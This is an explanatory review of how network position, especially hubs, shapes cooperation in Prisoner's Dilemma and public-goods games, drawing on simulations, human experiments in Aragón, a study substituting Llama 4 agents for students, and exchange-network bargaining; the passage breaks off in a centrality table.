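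In *Learning and innovative elements of strategy adoption rules expand cooperative network topologies* (2007), Q-learners cooperated about equally on average in small-world networks and in scale-free networks, which have a few large hubs. Near-total defection by the hubs would be consistent with this result, because there are too few hubs to change the average much.

In the gossip network of Song and colleagues, the hub was less cooperative than the peripheral agent. Repeated meetings can't explain this difference, because all the agents there met at random. Song and colleagues also found more cooperation in scale-free networks than in small-world or fully connected ones. They suggest that hubs anchor this cooperation, which fits poorly with the less cooperative hub in their own example.

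### Hubs that learn to cooperate

Hubs don't always defect when agents learn by Q-learning. In *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, Weng and Lee (2025) let each agent choose a separate action for each neighbour. An agent with 40 neighbours ran 40 learning processes, each with only three situations: both players cooperated last time, one did, or neither did. Agents could also leave a neighbour that had exploited them and look for a new one.

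When agents could change links after every round, hubs reached full cooperation, and agents with few links also cooperated widely. When they had to wait 100 rounds between changes, cooperation varied greatly and fell most among agents with few links. With a wait of 10,000 rounds, cooperation partly recovered among hubs.

A hub that decides separately for each neighbour avoids two possible difficulties. The number of situations it faces does not grow with its number of links, and it can punish one defector without punishing everyone else. The results are therefore consistent with hubs defecting in other settings because they must use a single action for many partners.

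However, some of these agents may have become hubs because they cooperated, since links can change and agents that mostly cooperate look for new partners that do the same. Running the same agents on a fixed network, once with a separate action for each neighbour and once with a single action for all of them, would show how much of the difference comes from being able to treat neighbours differently.

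## Why hubs favour cooperation when agents imitate each other

Ku and colleagues' Q-learning hubs almost never cooperated, but when agents learn by imitation, cooperation usually survives more easily in a network with hubs. Santos and Pacheco (2005) made this result well known in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation*. According to *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, a later paper that questions the result, they found that cooperation became the dominant behaviour across the entire range of payoffs they tried.

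The agents in these models don't plan ahead or estimate anything. Each agent plays one round with every neighbour, adds up its payoffs and compares the total with that of a neighbour picked at random. In the version that Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009) use in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, the chance that it copies the neighbour's strategy is

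1 / (1 + e^(−β × (neighbour's total − own total)))

They set β to 10, so an agent copies a neighbour that is half a point ahead more than 99% of the time.

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, compared networks of 10,000 agents. When every agent was linked to every other, cooperators died out in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They survived under mild payoffs when agents differed a little in their number of links, and under a wider range of payoffs in scale-free networks, which have large hubs. The results were the same for populations of 100 to 100,000. Losing points to a defector was a bigger obstacle to cooperation than the temptation to exploit a cooperator.

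### A defecting hub and a cooperating hub

A small example shows why hubs help cooperation. An agent that cooperates gives up 0.5 points, and its partner gains 1.5. Two cooperators therefore get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 1.5 while the cooperator loses 0.5. The example has two separate stars, each with a hub and eight outer agents, four of whom cooperate at the start. One hub defects and the other cooperates. An outer agent can compare itself only with its hub, and we assume that one outer agent per star copies the hub after each round.

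| Round | Defecting hub: cooperating neighbours | Defecting hub: payoff | Cooperating hub: cooperating neighbours | Cooperating hub: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The defecting hub starts with three times the payoff of the cooperating hub. Its cooperating neighbours lose 0.5 points each, so they copy it, and each one that switches to defection lowers the hub's payoff by 1.5 points. By round 5 the hub has no cooperating neighbours left to exploit. The cooperating hub earns only 2 points at first, but its defecting neighbours earn 1.5, so they copy it, and each one that switches to cooperation raises the hub's payoff by 1.5 points.

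However, the cooperating hub needs enough cooperating neighbours at the start. With only three, it would earn 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, less than a defecting neighbour, and would probably start defecting. In general, a cooperator with z links earns more than a neighbour that exploits only this one cooperator if more than 1 + z/3 of the cooperator's neighbours also cooperate. That means at least three out of four neighbours, four out of eight, or 28 out of 80. A large hub therefore needs more cooperating neighbours than a small one, but a smaller share of them.

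Pacheco and colleagues measured whether cooperation tended to grow or shrink from different starting points. In scale-free networks, it grew when the share of cooperators was above a threshold and shrank when the share was below it. Each pair of neighbours played a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the population as a whole was in effect playing a coordination game, in which agents do best by doing what most others do. *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012) reports the same for networks where agents have unequal numbers of links. When everyone had about the same number, cooperators and defectors tended to coexist.

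### Links between hubs

From round 3 the cooperating hub earns more than the defecting one. If the two hubs were linked, the defecting hub might now copy the cooperating one. It would then have two cooperating outer agents and six defecting ones, and its payoff from them would be 2 − 3 = −1, while each of the six defectors would get 1.5. It would soon copy one of them and defect again. To earn more than the defectors, it would need links to three cooperating hubs, which would bring its payoff to 2.

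Cooperation should spread from hub to hub more easily if hubs have several links to each other. Santos and colleagues tested this with two kinds of scale-free network that had the same distribution of links per agent. In one, agents were linked at random. The other was a Barabási–Albert network, where the oldest agents have the most links and many of those links are with each other. Cooperation survived harsher payoffs in the Barabási–Albert network.

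Li, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*, found a scale-free network that inhibits cooperation. They attribute this to the lack of links between old, well-connected agents and the long paths that result. Among Son, Hailes and Musolesi's Q-learners, however, long paths were associated with less defection, so the effect of long paths on cooperation may depend on how agents learn.

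### One contribution shared among many games

A cooperating hub with eight links incurs the cost of cooperating eight times. Pacheco and colleagues asked what happens if it incurs that cost only once. They compared this to a celebrity's gift to charity. The gift may be small for the celebrity, but it leads many others to give because people copy the act of giving rather than the amount.

In their game, a cooperator puts c points into a pot, the pot grows by a factor of F, and the two players split it equally. With c = 2 and F = 1.5, the partner gets 1.5 and the cooperator is down 0.5, as in the stars above. Under the shared-cost rule, each cooperator divides its 2 points equally among all its games. An outer agent has only one game, so nothing changes for it. The hub puts 0.25 into each of its eight games, which gives each neighbour 0.19 and leaves the hub down 0.5 in total.

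In round 1 the cooperating hub therefore earns 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 instead of 2, almost as much as the defecting hub. Its defecting neighbours get 0.19 each instead of 1.5. The hub now needs only one cooperating neighbour to earn more than they do, instead of four. A defecting hub that switches to cooperation in round 3 would also keep cooperating, because it would earn 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

The simulations, with 1,000 agents and an average of four links, showed a similar jump. When each cooperator split one cost across all its games, cooperation increased greatly in scale-free networks and moderately in networks with smaller hubs, but there was no real difference when everyone had the same number of links. Splitting the cost also let cooperation survive in denser networks. With F = 1.8, cooperators who paid for every game could hardly survive above an average of 10 links, while those who split one cost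 survived up to an average of about 40. In scale-free networks of 500 agents, the number of cooperators needed for cooperation to grow fell to two or three, provided they were neighbours.

These figures count cooperators, though, and not how much they contribute or how well everyone does. When all nine agents in the star cooperate, the payoffs are:

| | Hub | Each outer agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
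| Cost paid in every game | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| One cost shared among games | 11.5 | −0.31 | 9 |

With a shared cost, the outer agents would be better off if everyone defected, since they would then get 0 instead of a loss. They keep cooperating because they copy a rich hub's strategy, although the hub is rich because of its position. The loss would be smaller in the simulated networks, where outer agents have more than one link and also receive something from each other. Still, more cooperators can mean a smaller total contribution and a much more unequal result.

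*Social diversity promotes the emergence of cooperation in public goods games* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2008) extended the idea from pairs to groups. Each agent forms a group with all its neighbours, so an agent with k links takes part in k + 1 public-goods games. If each agent splits one contribution equally among its games, an agent with one link puts half into each of two games, while a hub with 40 links puts about 2% into each of 41. In Pacheco and colleagues' summary of the result, such differences in contributions greatly favour cooperation.

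Results from two-player games don't automatically carry over to group games. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, point out that two unlinked agents can still affect each other if they belong to the same group. In a star network, for example, the outer agents never play each other in the two-player game, but in the group game they all belong to the hub's group.

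### When the hubs start as defectors

Both hubs in the example had the same number of cooperating neighbours at the start. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, asked how much the outcome depends on the hubs' starting strategies. They simulated populations of 1,000 agents with random starting strategies and varied how unequally the links were distributed.

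When links were distributed more unequally, cooperation could survive under harsher payoffs, but it was no longer certain to win under mild ones. In the cases that could go either way, the hubs' starting strategies strongly predicted the outcome, while those of other agents predicted little. Because the starting strategies were random, this is good evidence that the hubs' choices decide the outcome. When agents copied each other with a lot of randomness, cooperators were certain to win over the widest range of payoffs if inequality was intermediate. Cooperation rarely lasted if only the hubs cooperated.

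#### One defector at a time

Simko and Csermely (2013), in *Nodes Having a Major Influence to Break Cooperation Define a Novel Centrality*, turned this kind of influence into a measure of network position called game centrality. An agent's game centrality is the average share of defectors over the last 50 rounds when that agent starts as the only defector. In most of their simulations, two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got 6 while the cooperator got 0. Agents copied their best-earning neighbour.

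The first test of game centrality used a well-known record of friendships in a university karate club that split in two after a dispute. The five members with the highest game centrality also had the five highest degrees, and all were among the seven with the highest betweenness. The instructor and president had the highest betweenness, but two other members had higher game centrality. The network is too small, and its hubs and brokers overlap too much, to tell which kind of position matters more.

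A second network, from a strike at a wood-products factory, gives more evidence about brokers. Management first asked two union negotiators to explain a new pay package to the workers, but this failed. It then asked two other workers, who stood where the factory's three social groups overlapped, and the strike soon ended. Simko and Csermely simulated the strike on this network, treating striking as cooperation and starting one pair or the other as defectors. The pair at the overlap ended the strike in every simulation, while the original negotiators ended it in only 8%. These results match what happened, but they concern a single event whose outcome the researchers already knew.

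They also used a network of 2,444 yeast proteins as a large test case, with 30 defectors at the start:

| Where the 30 defectors started | Average share of defectors at the end |
|---|---|
| Hubs in the middle of a group | 79% |
| Hubs that often connect groups | 72% |
| Random places | 66% |

Defectors at hubs inside groups reduced cooperation more than defectors at hubs between groups, the opposite of what one might expect from the factory. But 30 defectors in random positions also reduced cooperation greatly, so position made only a modest difference with these payoffs. A single defector usually had little effect, and could bring cooperation below 90% from only 171 of the 2,444 positions.

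All these tests put defectors among cooperators. Placing a few cooperating hubs among defectors would show whether hubs are as good at starting cooperation as they are at breaking it.

#### Influence through chains of links

A hub reaches many agents directly, but an agent with few links might reach more agents through chains of links. In a network with one-way links, control centrality measures how many agents an agent can steer in this way. Ebrahimi, Yousefi and colleagues (2021), in *Nodes with the highest control power play an important role*, compared it with degree in a public-goods game. They made 80 of 400 agents free-riders at the start, chosen in one of four ways: by highest control centrality, by most outgoing links, as a cluster of neighbours, or at random.

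They conclude that free-riders with high control centrality reduce cooperation most. That was the result in their dense networks, which averaged 20 links, but in sparse networks averaging 10, they describe hubs and clusters as doing more damage than agents with high control centrality. The results from real networks were also mixed. In an example with seven agents, two free-riders with high control centrality wiped out cooperation, while two free-riding hubs left three cooperators and two free-riders in random positions left two. Chains of links clearly can matter, but this isn't strong evidence that control centrality is generally a better guide than degree.

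### If payoffs don't add up over links

The cooperating hub outscores its neighbours because agents compare total payoffs and the hub collects payoffs from more links. If agents compared their average payoff per link instead, the hub with four cooperating neighbours out of eight would score 2/8 = 0.25. With seven out of eight it would score 0.81, while its remaining defecting neighbour would score 1.5. A cooperator can never average more than 1, so the hub could not outscore a neighbour that exploits it.

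Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, simulated a similar case. Before an agent decides whether to copy a neighbour, each of the two plays a single game with one of its own neighbours, so a hub earns no more than anyone else. In networks of 10,000 agents, overall cooperation was highest when all agents had the same number of links and lowest in scale-free networks, the reverse of the usual ranking.

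Cooperation still survived in sparse networks of every type. The benefit of cooperating had to be more than roughly k − 1 times its cost, where k is the average number of links per agent. In the star example the benefit is three times the cost, so cooperation would last only in networks with fewer than about four links per agent. Links among hubs still seemed to help, since scale-free networks had more cooperation when well-connected agents tended to link to each other.

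Masuda (2007) objected in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* that charging for links has a similar effect to averaging. Suppose every link in the star costs each of its two agents 0.5 points a round, whatever their strategies. The hub then loses 4 points a round and each outer agent loses 0.5. To get ahead of the defectors, a cooperating hub now needs seven of its eight neighbours to cooperate, instead of four. At 0.75 points per link, it can't get ahead of even a single remaining defector, although two cooperators still gain from the link between them.

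Total earnings are sometimes the right thing to compare. A trader with 40 partners may earn more than one with two, and others may notice the wealth without knowing how many partners it came from. In other cases each link takes up time, so a hub can't give each of 40 partners as much as a peripheral agent gives to one. In Harvest, all the agents pick apples from the same field, and a link doesn't bring a hub any more of them. It therefore makes little sense to expect hubs to favour cooperation without first asking whether links bring income.

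### If agents don't copy richer neighbours

The hub's higher income influences the outer agents in the star only because they compare total earnings and copy whoever earned more. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* reports that the results depend strongly on the rules agents use to update their strategies.

Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, describe a scenario in which random and small-world networks support cooperation even better than scale-free ones. They conclude that unequal numbers of links may be neither necessary nor sufficient for widespread cooperation. Part of their motivation was an experiment with people, described in the next section, in which hubs did not raise cooperation.

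The exact copying formula may matter less than these objections suggest. Iyer and Killingback got almost the same results with two different formulas, both of which let agents copy neighbours that earned more. The larger differences probably come from how agents add up their payoffs and whether they compare payoffs at all.

### A common stock with punishment along the links

Farahbakhsh (2021), in *Modeling human-coupled common pool resource systems with techniques in evolutionary game theory*, compared imitation with a different rule in a common-pool game. All 225 agents harvest one stock, which regrows more slowly as it nears its limit or runs low. The links determine which neighbours an agent can copy and which it can punish. If R is the size of the stock, from 0 to 1, the payoffs are proportional to

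cooperator: cR − a p n_D (1 − R)

defector: dR − p n_C (1 − R)

The agent has n_D defecting neighbours and n_C cooperating neighbours. At the standard settings, a cooperator takes c = 0.3 times an equal share and a defector takes d = 1.4 times an equal share. Each cooperator fines each defecting neighbour p = 0.2 and loses a tenth of that amount itself (a = 0.1). The factor 1 − R makes the fines heavier as the stock runs down.

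One agent at a time reconsiders its strategy. Under imitation, it copies the neighbour with the highest total earnings since the start, if that total is higher than its own. Under best response, it works out what the other strategy would earn in the next round and switches if this is more than its average earnings so far. Farahbakhsh ran both rules on four types of network with an average of four links per agent.

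Best response led to more cooperators, a larger stock and less inequality. The stock also survived in more runs, but that difference was not statistically significant. The type of network had little effect on the stock or on the number of cooperators, so hubs didn't increase cooperation as they do in the pairwise games.

The payoff formulas suggest why. When the stock is half full, a hub with 20 links that defects while half its neighbours cooperate earns 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. If they all copy it, the fines stop and it earns 0.7. A cooperating hub's payoff rises only from 0.05 to 0.15 when its defecting neighbours copy it. Being copied therefore raises the defecting hub's payoff by 1.0, ten times the cooperating hub's gain, whereas in the star it ruined a defecting hub's payoff.

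The stock starts full, when there are no fines and defectors earn 1.4 against the cooperators' 0.3. Imitators compare lifetime totals, so this early lead can keep them copying a defecting hub long after defection has become unprofitable and the hub is earning −0.3. Farahbakhsh found clusters of defectors around well-connected agents in scale-free networks under imitation. The neighbours kept copying a rich defector even as they fell into debt themselves, and debt was more common in these networks than in any other type.

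Under best response, having many links should push an agent towards cooperation. If all its neighbours cooperate, an agent with two links earns more by cooperating than by defecting only when the stock is below about 27% of its maximum. For a hub with 20 links, the threshold is 78%. As the stock shrinks, hubs with cooperating neighbours should therefore be the first to start cooperating. Consistent with this, Farahbakhsh notes that clusters in scale-free networks were more likely to have a cooperator at the centre under best response, but doesn't report how often agents cooperated by number of links.

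The comparison doesn't show that copying itself caused the damage, because the imitators also judged the other strategy by its past earnings, while best-response agents calculated what it would earn from the current stock. Letting the imitators compare only the last round's earnings would show how much of the damage came from copying and how much from relying on earnings from when the stock was full.

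## People and language models on the same two networks

According to most of the imitation models, people should cooperate more in a network with hubs. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain, and found that hubs made very little difference. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) replaced the students with language models.

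### 1,229 students

The first network was a square grid of 625 students with four neighbours each. The second had another 604 students, most with two or three neighbours and a few with up to 16. In every round, each student chose one action to play against all neighbours. Two cooperators got 7 points each, a defector got 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector got 0. Cooperating therefore earned a student 3 points fewer than defecting for each neighbour who cooperated, and made no difference for each neighbour who defected.

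The students kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds. Cooperation started at around 60%, dropped quickly to about 40% and then drifted down towards 30%. The students then played another 59 rounds in which their neighbours changed every round but their number of neighbours stayed the same. Cooperation was low from the start of these rounds.

With fixed neighbours, the average rate of cooperation was 0.368 on the grid and 0.405 in the network with hubs. With reshuffled neighbours, the rates were 0.292 and 0.322. Students in the network with hubs cooperated slightly more in both cases, by 0.037 with fixed neighbours and 0.030 with reshuffled ones, so lasting ties to a hub can explain very little of the gap. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute the gap to a small difference in how the two groups started. The drop after reshuffling is harder to interpret, because the reshuffled rounds always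 came second and the students may have learned to defect by then.

They also report that individual cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the two networks, but their test seems to have compared the wrong numbers. The mean they list for both groups is 0.03703, or 1/27, which is the average height of 27 histogram bars that add up to 1. Comparing 27 bars is unlikely to detect a difference between the networks, even with 1,229 people. If we treat each student as an independent observation, the gap in cooperation with fixed neighbours is about four standard errors. That overstates the evidence, since neighbours influence each other and there was only one network of each kind. The gap may well be real, but it is far smaller than the researchers expected from the imitation models.

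### Did the hubs behave differently?

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues plotted average cooperation against the number of neighbours and found no statistically significant trend. Cooperation may have fallen slightly as the number of neighbours rose just above two, mainly in the reshuffled rounds. When neighbours were fixed, cooperation did not differ significantly among students with two, three and four neighbours. They reported no separate results for brokers.

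They point out that the network had few hubs, so the averages for hubs are imprecise. The formula they used to build it implies that about 345 of the 604 students had two neighbours and only about 17 had ten or more. Students varied enough that an average over 17 of them has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 percentage points, so hubs could have cooperated somewhat more or less than everyone else without the difference being detectable. But a difference as large as the one Ku and colleagues found, where Q-learning hubs almost never cooperated, would have been visible.

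The spread of individual rates also suggests that the number of neighbours mattered little. The standard deviation of these rates was 0.158 in the network with hubs and 0.170 on the grid, where everyone had four neighbours. If having more neighbours had strongly changed what students did, their rates should have varied more in the network with hubs.

### The students could not see who was rich

After each round, students saw what their neighbours had done and earned. But the screen rescaled each neighbour's earnings to the viewer's own number of neighbours, so that nobody could work out how many links a neighbour had.

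Suppose a student with two neighbours is linked to a cooperating hub and to a defector. Half of the hub's 16 neighbours cooperate, so it earns 8 × 7 = 56 points. The defector has two cooperating neighbours and earns 20. A student who copied the neighbour with the highest total would copy the hub, but the student's screen shows the hub's earnings as 56/16 × 2 = 7 and the defector's as 20. Students in the experiment therefore did not see the total earnings that make hubs influential in the imitation models.

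Showing the totals might not have changed much, because the students did not respond even to the earnings they could see. The largest gap in earnings per link between cooperators and defectors around a student did not predict that student's next choice. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* gives a good reason for people to ignore such gaps. A neighbour who earns more may have a very different set of neighbours, and a peripheral agent that copies a hub's strategy does not get the hub's links. Still, nobody in this experiment had the chance to copy a hub whose high total earnings they could see.

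### Why conditional cooperation takes away the hub's advantage

The students did respond to what their neighbours had done. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted straight lines to the chance of cooperating, with these results at the two extremes:

| Network | Student's own last action | No neighbours cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Grid | Defected | 35% | 20% |
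| With hubs | Cooperated | 48% | 60% |
| With hubs | Defected | 31% | 28% |

Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if their neighbours had cooperated too. Students who had just defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate among cooperative neighbours. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, first found it on a smaller grid with the same payoffs. In a later simulation study, *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) count at least five independent experiments that show it.

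Under a rule like this, only the share of cooperating neighbours matters. A hub with 8 cooperating neighbours out of 16 is as likely to cooperate as a peripheral agent with one out of two. The hub earns eight times as much, but its neighbours ignore this, so they don't copy it as imitators would copy a high-earning hub.

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, checked this with 10,000 simulated agents. Some mostly cooperated, some mostly defected, and the rest followed the rule that Grujić and colleagues had observed. Average cooperation was the same on a grid, in a random network, in a scale-free network and in a population without fixed links. The network strongly affected only the distribution of earnings.

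A hub can still influence its neighbours through its actions, but the fitted lines imply that this influence is weak. If a hub switches from defection to cooperation, a neighbour with only two links sees its share of cooperating neighbours rise by 50 percentage points. That raises the neighbour's chance of cooperating by about 6 percentage points if it cooperated last time, and lowers it by about 1 point if it defected. About 40% of students cooperate, so the average gain is less than 2 points. Even with 16 such neighbours, the hub's switch would add only about a quarter of a cooperator on average in the next round. On the grid, the same calculation gives a slightly negative effect, and neither figure is clearly different from zero.

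The "mood" may be weaker than it looks. In both networks, students were just over 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperating than after defecting. Part of this gap would exist even if each student cooperated at a fixed personal rate, because most of the choices that follow cooperation come from frequent cooperators. Differences in the students' rates would produce a gap of about 10 points. The software also chose for any student who took longer than 20 seconds, repeating that student's last action nine times out of ten. These automatic choices made up about a tenth of the total and would add roughly another 8 points. The two effects could explain most of the gap, but not how students responded to their neighbours.

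#### Does ignoring neighbours' earnings always remove the effect of the network?

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, argue that whether a network affects cooperation depends on how agents change strategy. They tested seven rules for changing strategy on several kinds of network. The outcome often depended on the network when agents compared earnings with their neighbours, but not when they copied a random neighbour, calculated their best reply or learned from their own rewards.

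In their other paper, Cimini and Sánchez simulated agents whose moody rules could change. Only reinforcement learning led the agents to settle on rules like those of the people in the experiments. Cooperation stayed at around 30% whatever the network, as long as agents were satisfied with the payoff for mutual cooperation but not for mutual defection. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) also attributes the pattern to learning from reward.

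The general claim is too broad. Ku and colleagues' Q-learners knew nothing about their neighbours' earnings either, yet the hubs defected far more than agents with four links. Unlike Cimini and Sánchez's learners, these Q-learners could learn a separate response for each number of cooperating neighbours. When agents ignore their neighbours' earnings, hubs lose the advantage they have among imitators, but they may still learn to behave differently for other reasons.

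Another objection is that the benefit of cooperating was too small. According to *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, theory predicts that a network helps cooperation when the benefit divided by the cost is greater than the average number of neighbours. Most experiments did not meet this condition, and later ones that did found more cooperation. It is unclear whether the students' game met it, because cooperating cost them 3 points against a cooperator and nothing against a defector. The later experiments don't provide evidence about hubs either, because they used rings in which everyone had the same number of neighbours, according to *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018).

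### Planted contributors in a public-goods game

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, used a game with graded contributions. Each of 24 online players received 10 points per round for 10 rounds and decided how many to contribute. Every point contributed returned 0.4 points to the giver and gave 0.4 to each of the giver's five neighbours. If everyone contributed everything, each player ended a round with 24 points instead of 10, but the giver still lost 0.6 points on each point contributed.

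The researchers compared five network structures, ranging from four separate groups of six players to a random network. All of a player's neighbours were linked to each other in the separate groups, but few were in the random network. Average contributions did not differ significantly between structures in any round. The experiment included only three to eight games per structure, so it could have missed a small effect.

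Every player had five neighbours, so there were no hubs to test. Some networks contained brokers. In one, two of every six players had a link to another group, but Suri and Watts don't report what those players contributed.

The researchers then replaced four of the 24 players with programs that always gave 10 points or always gave nothing, without telling the others. Almost every person had exactly one of these programs as a neighbour. Full contributors raised the other players' contributions and zero contributors lowered them. The effect was no larger in the tightly knit structures. Linked players gave more similar amounts, but those amounts could be high or low.

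For each extra point that a fully contributing program gave, people gave 0.8 to 1.4 extra points in total, depending on the structure. This is an average of roughly 0.2 points from each of the program's five neighbours, a clearer response than the students' lines imply. If this held in larger neighbourhoods, a generous hub could raise contributions considerably just by having many neighbours, even if it behaved like anyone else.

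In a third set of games, Suri and Watts placed the full contributors in adjacent pairs. People next to two of them gave more than people next to none but less than people next to one, apparently because too much generosity nearby invites free-riding. People two steps away gave slightly less than players in the same places had given in ordinary games, so the full contributors did not raise giving beyond their direct neighbours. This counts against the idea that a broker could spread cooperation from one group to the next.

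### Language models in the students' places

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues gave language models the same payoffs, networks and sequence of reshuffled links as the students. Each agent's prompt described what its neighbours had done and earned in the previous round, with earnings rescaled as they were for the students. The prompts called the two actions green and brown to make the game harder to recognise. The students' instructions had also used colours.

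They first tried nine open-weight models on the grid, all of them well behind today's best. The models cooperated at very different rates. A version of Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the students, and the researchers used it for the main comparison:

| | Students: average (standard deviation) | Llama 4 agents: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
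| Hubs, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Grid, reshuffled | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Hubs, reshuffled | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

With fixed neighbours, the Llama 4 agents cooperated a little less than the students. Their cooperation also fell early and then levelled off, and it was about the same in both networks. Reshuffling neighbours lowered the students' average cooperation in the network with hubs but raised the agents' average there. The gap between the two reshuffled networks was 0.12 for the agents, four times the students' gap. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that the model reproduces the absence of a network effect, but this holds only for the fixed networks.

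#### Too little variation, except where positions differ

On the grid, the agents' cooperation rates varied only slightly more than they would by chance. If every agent had cooperated at random 29% of the time, the standard deviation of their rates over 51 rounds would have been about 0.064, and it was 0.069. The students' rates varied more than twice as much as the agents'.

In the network with hubs, the agents' standard deviation rose to 0.148. All of them ran the same model, so the extra variation must come mainly from how many neighbours they had or who those neighbours were. In the reshuffled rounds, the standard deviation was 0.089, compared with about 0.063 expected from chance. No agent kept its neighbours in those rounds, so the only lasting difference between agents was their number of neighbours, which each agent saw in its prompts. The Llama 4 agents therefore probably behaved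 differently depending on how many neighbours they had, although the students showed no clear sign of this. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues don't break cooperation down by number of neighbours, so we don't know whether the hubs cooperated more or less.

#### A different response to neighbours

The agents also used a different rule from the students. Their cooperation mostly depended on their neighbours' last actions, but often more steeply. After defecting on the grid, agents responded to their neighbours in the opposite direction to the students. In the fixed networks, an agent's chance of cooperating again after it had cooperated typically differed from the students' by 35 to 40 percentage points.

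Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced some agents with programs that chose at random. On the grid, the level and spread of cooperation came closest to the students' when 50% to 60% of the agents were random, and the match was worst at 90%, the highest share they tried. However, the match in the response after cooperating kept improving up to 90%, which makes sense because the students' response was weak and random agents have none. The simulation improved when random choice replaced half of the language models, so these results are not a good argument for using language models as stand-ins for people.

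#### Using such agents to study position

A match in average cooperation is very weak evidence about hubs. If all of the roughly 17 students with ten or more neighbours had switched from never cooperating to always cooperating, the network's average would have risen by less than 3 percentage points. The researchers chose Llama 4 because it matched people on the grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, so that choice did not test the effect of position.

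The wording of the prompt also matters. The prompt told the agents that their neighbours were human, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this substantially changed the agents' behaviour. It also told the agents to maximise their own points, a goal the students' tutorial did not set. An apparent effect of position could therefore depend on a sentence in the prompt or on the choice of model.

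Language models are a reasonable way to study how language models behave in different positions, but using them to predict what people would do as hubs requires comparing agents and people with the same number of neighbours. The researchers already have the data for that comparison, since every Llama 4 agent took the place of a particular student. They could also run the agents again without telling them how many neighbours they have, to see how much of the extra variation comes from being told the number.

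## People in unequal positions: exchange, irrigation and fisheries

The students in Aragón all played by the same rules, whether they had two neighbours or sixteen. In real networks, some positions come with an advantage. A trader may be the only buyer for several sellers, a farmer at the top of a canal gets the water first, and a fisher with friends in two rival groups may hear about more shoals. Researchers have often measured what people in such positions earn, but less often how much they contribute to a common resource or leave for others, which may not follow from their earnings.

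### Bargaining on a line of five

Karen Cook, Richard Emerson and colleagues (1983) had people bargain in small networks and compared their earnings with how central they were. *Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987) reports the results and offers an explanation. One network was a line of five people, A–B–C–D–E. In each round, any two neighbours could split 24 points if they agreed on the terms, but each person could make only one deal. A and E could also deal with each other, but they had only 8 points to split.

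| Position | Degree (24-point links) | Betweenness | Average points per 24-point deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (the middle) | 2 | 4 | 10.0 |
| B and D | 2 | 3 | 14.0 from C, 15.4 from A or E |
| A and E (the ends) | 1 | 0 | 8.6 |

No one on the line is more central than C, yet B and D got the better of their deals with everyone, including C.

Every 24-point deal involves B or D, so there can be at most two per round, and at least one of A, C and E goes without one. Suppose A trades with B, D trades with E, and C gets nothing. In the next round, C can offer B better terms than A did. A then has to match the offer or hope that E is free to split the 8 points. B and D rarely need to make such concessions, because each always has two people who want to trade. C also has two possible partners, but neither depends on C.

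The gap is wider per round than per deal. If both large deals always happen and A, C and E are left out equally often, B and D average about 15 points a round, C 6.7, and A and E 5.7 each.

This explanation assumes that people who keep missing out on trades lower their demands and people who keep trading raise theirs. *Actors' Responses to Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (1997) tested the assumption with experimental data from five networks. People generally responded this way, but the two responses were not symmetric, and they varied with people's experience, the type of network and their position in it.

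#### When well-placed partners are a disadvantage

Bonacich expressed the argument as a formula. A person's score is

cᵢ = Σⱼ (α + β cⱼ)

where j runs over i's partners. The number α only sets the scale, while β sets how much the partners' own scores matter. If β is positive, partners with high scores raise a person's score. That suits communication, because well-informed contacts have more to pass on. If β is negative, partners with high scores lower it. That suits bargaining in which a deal with one partner rules out a deal with another, because a partner with good alternatives can hold out for more. With α = 1, the scores on the line are:

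| β | A and E | B and D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.46 | 6.15 | 6.92 |
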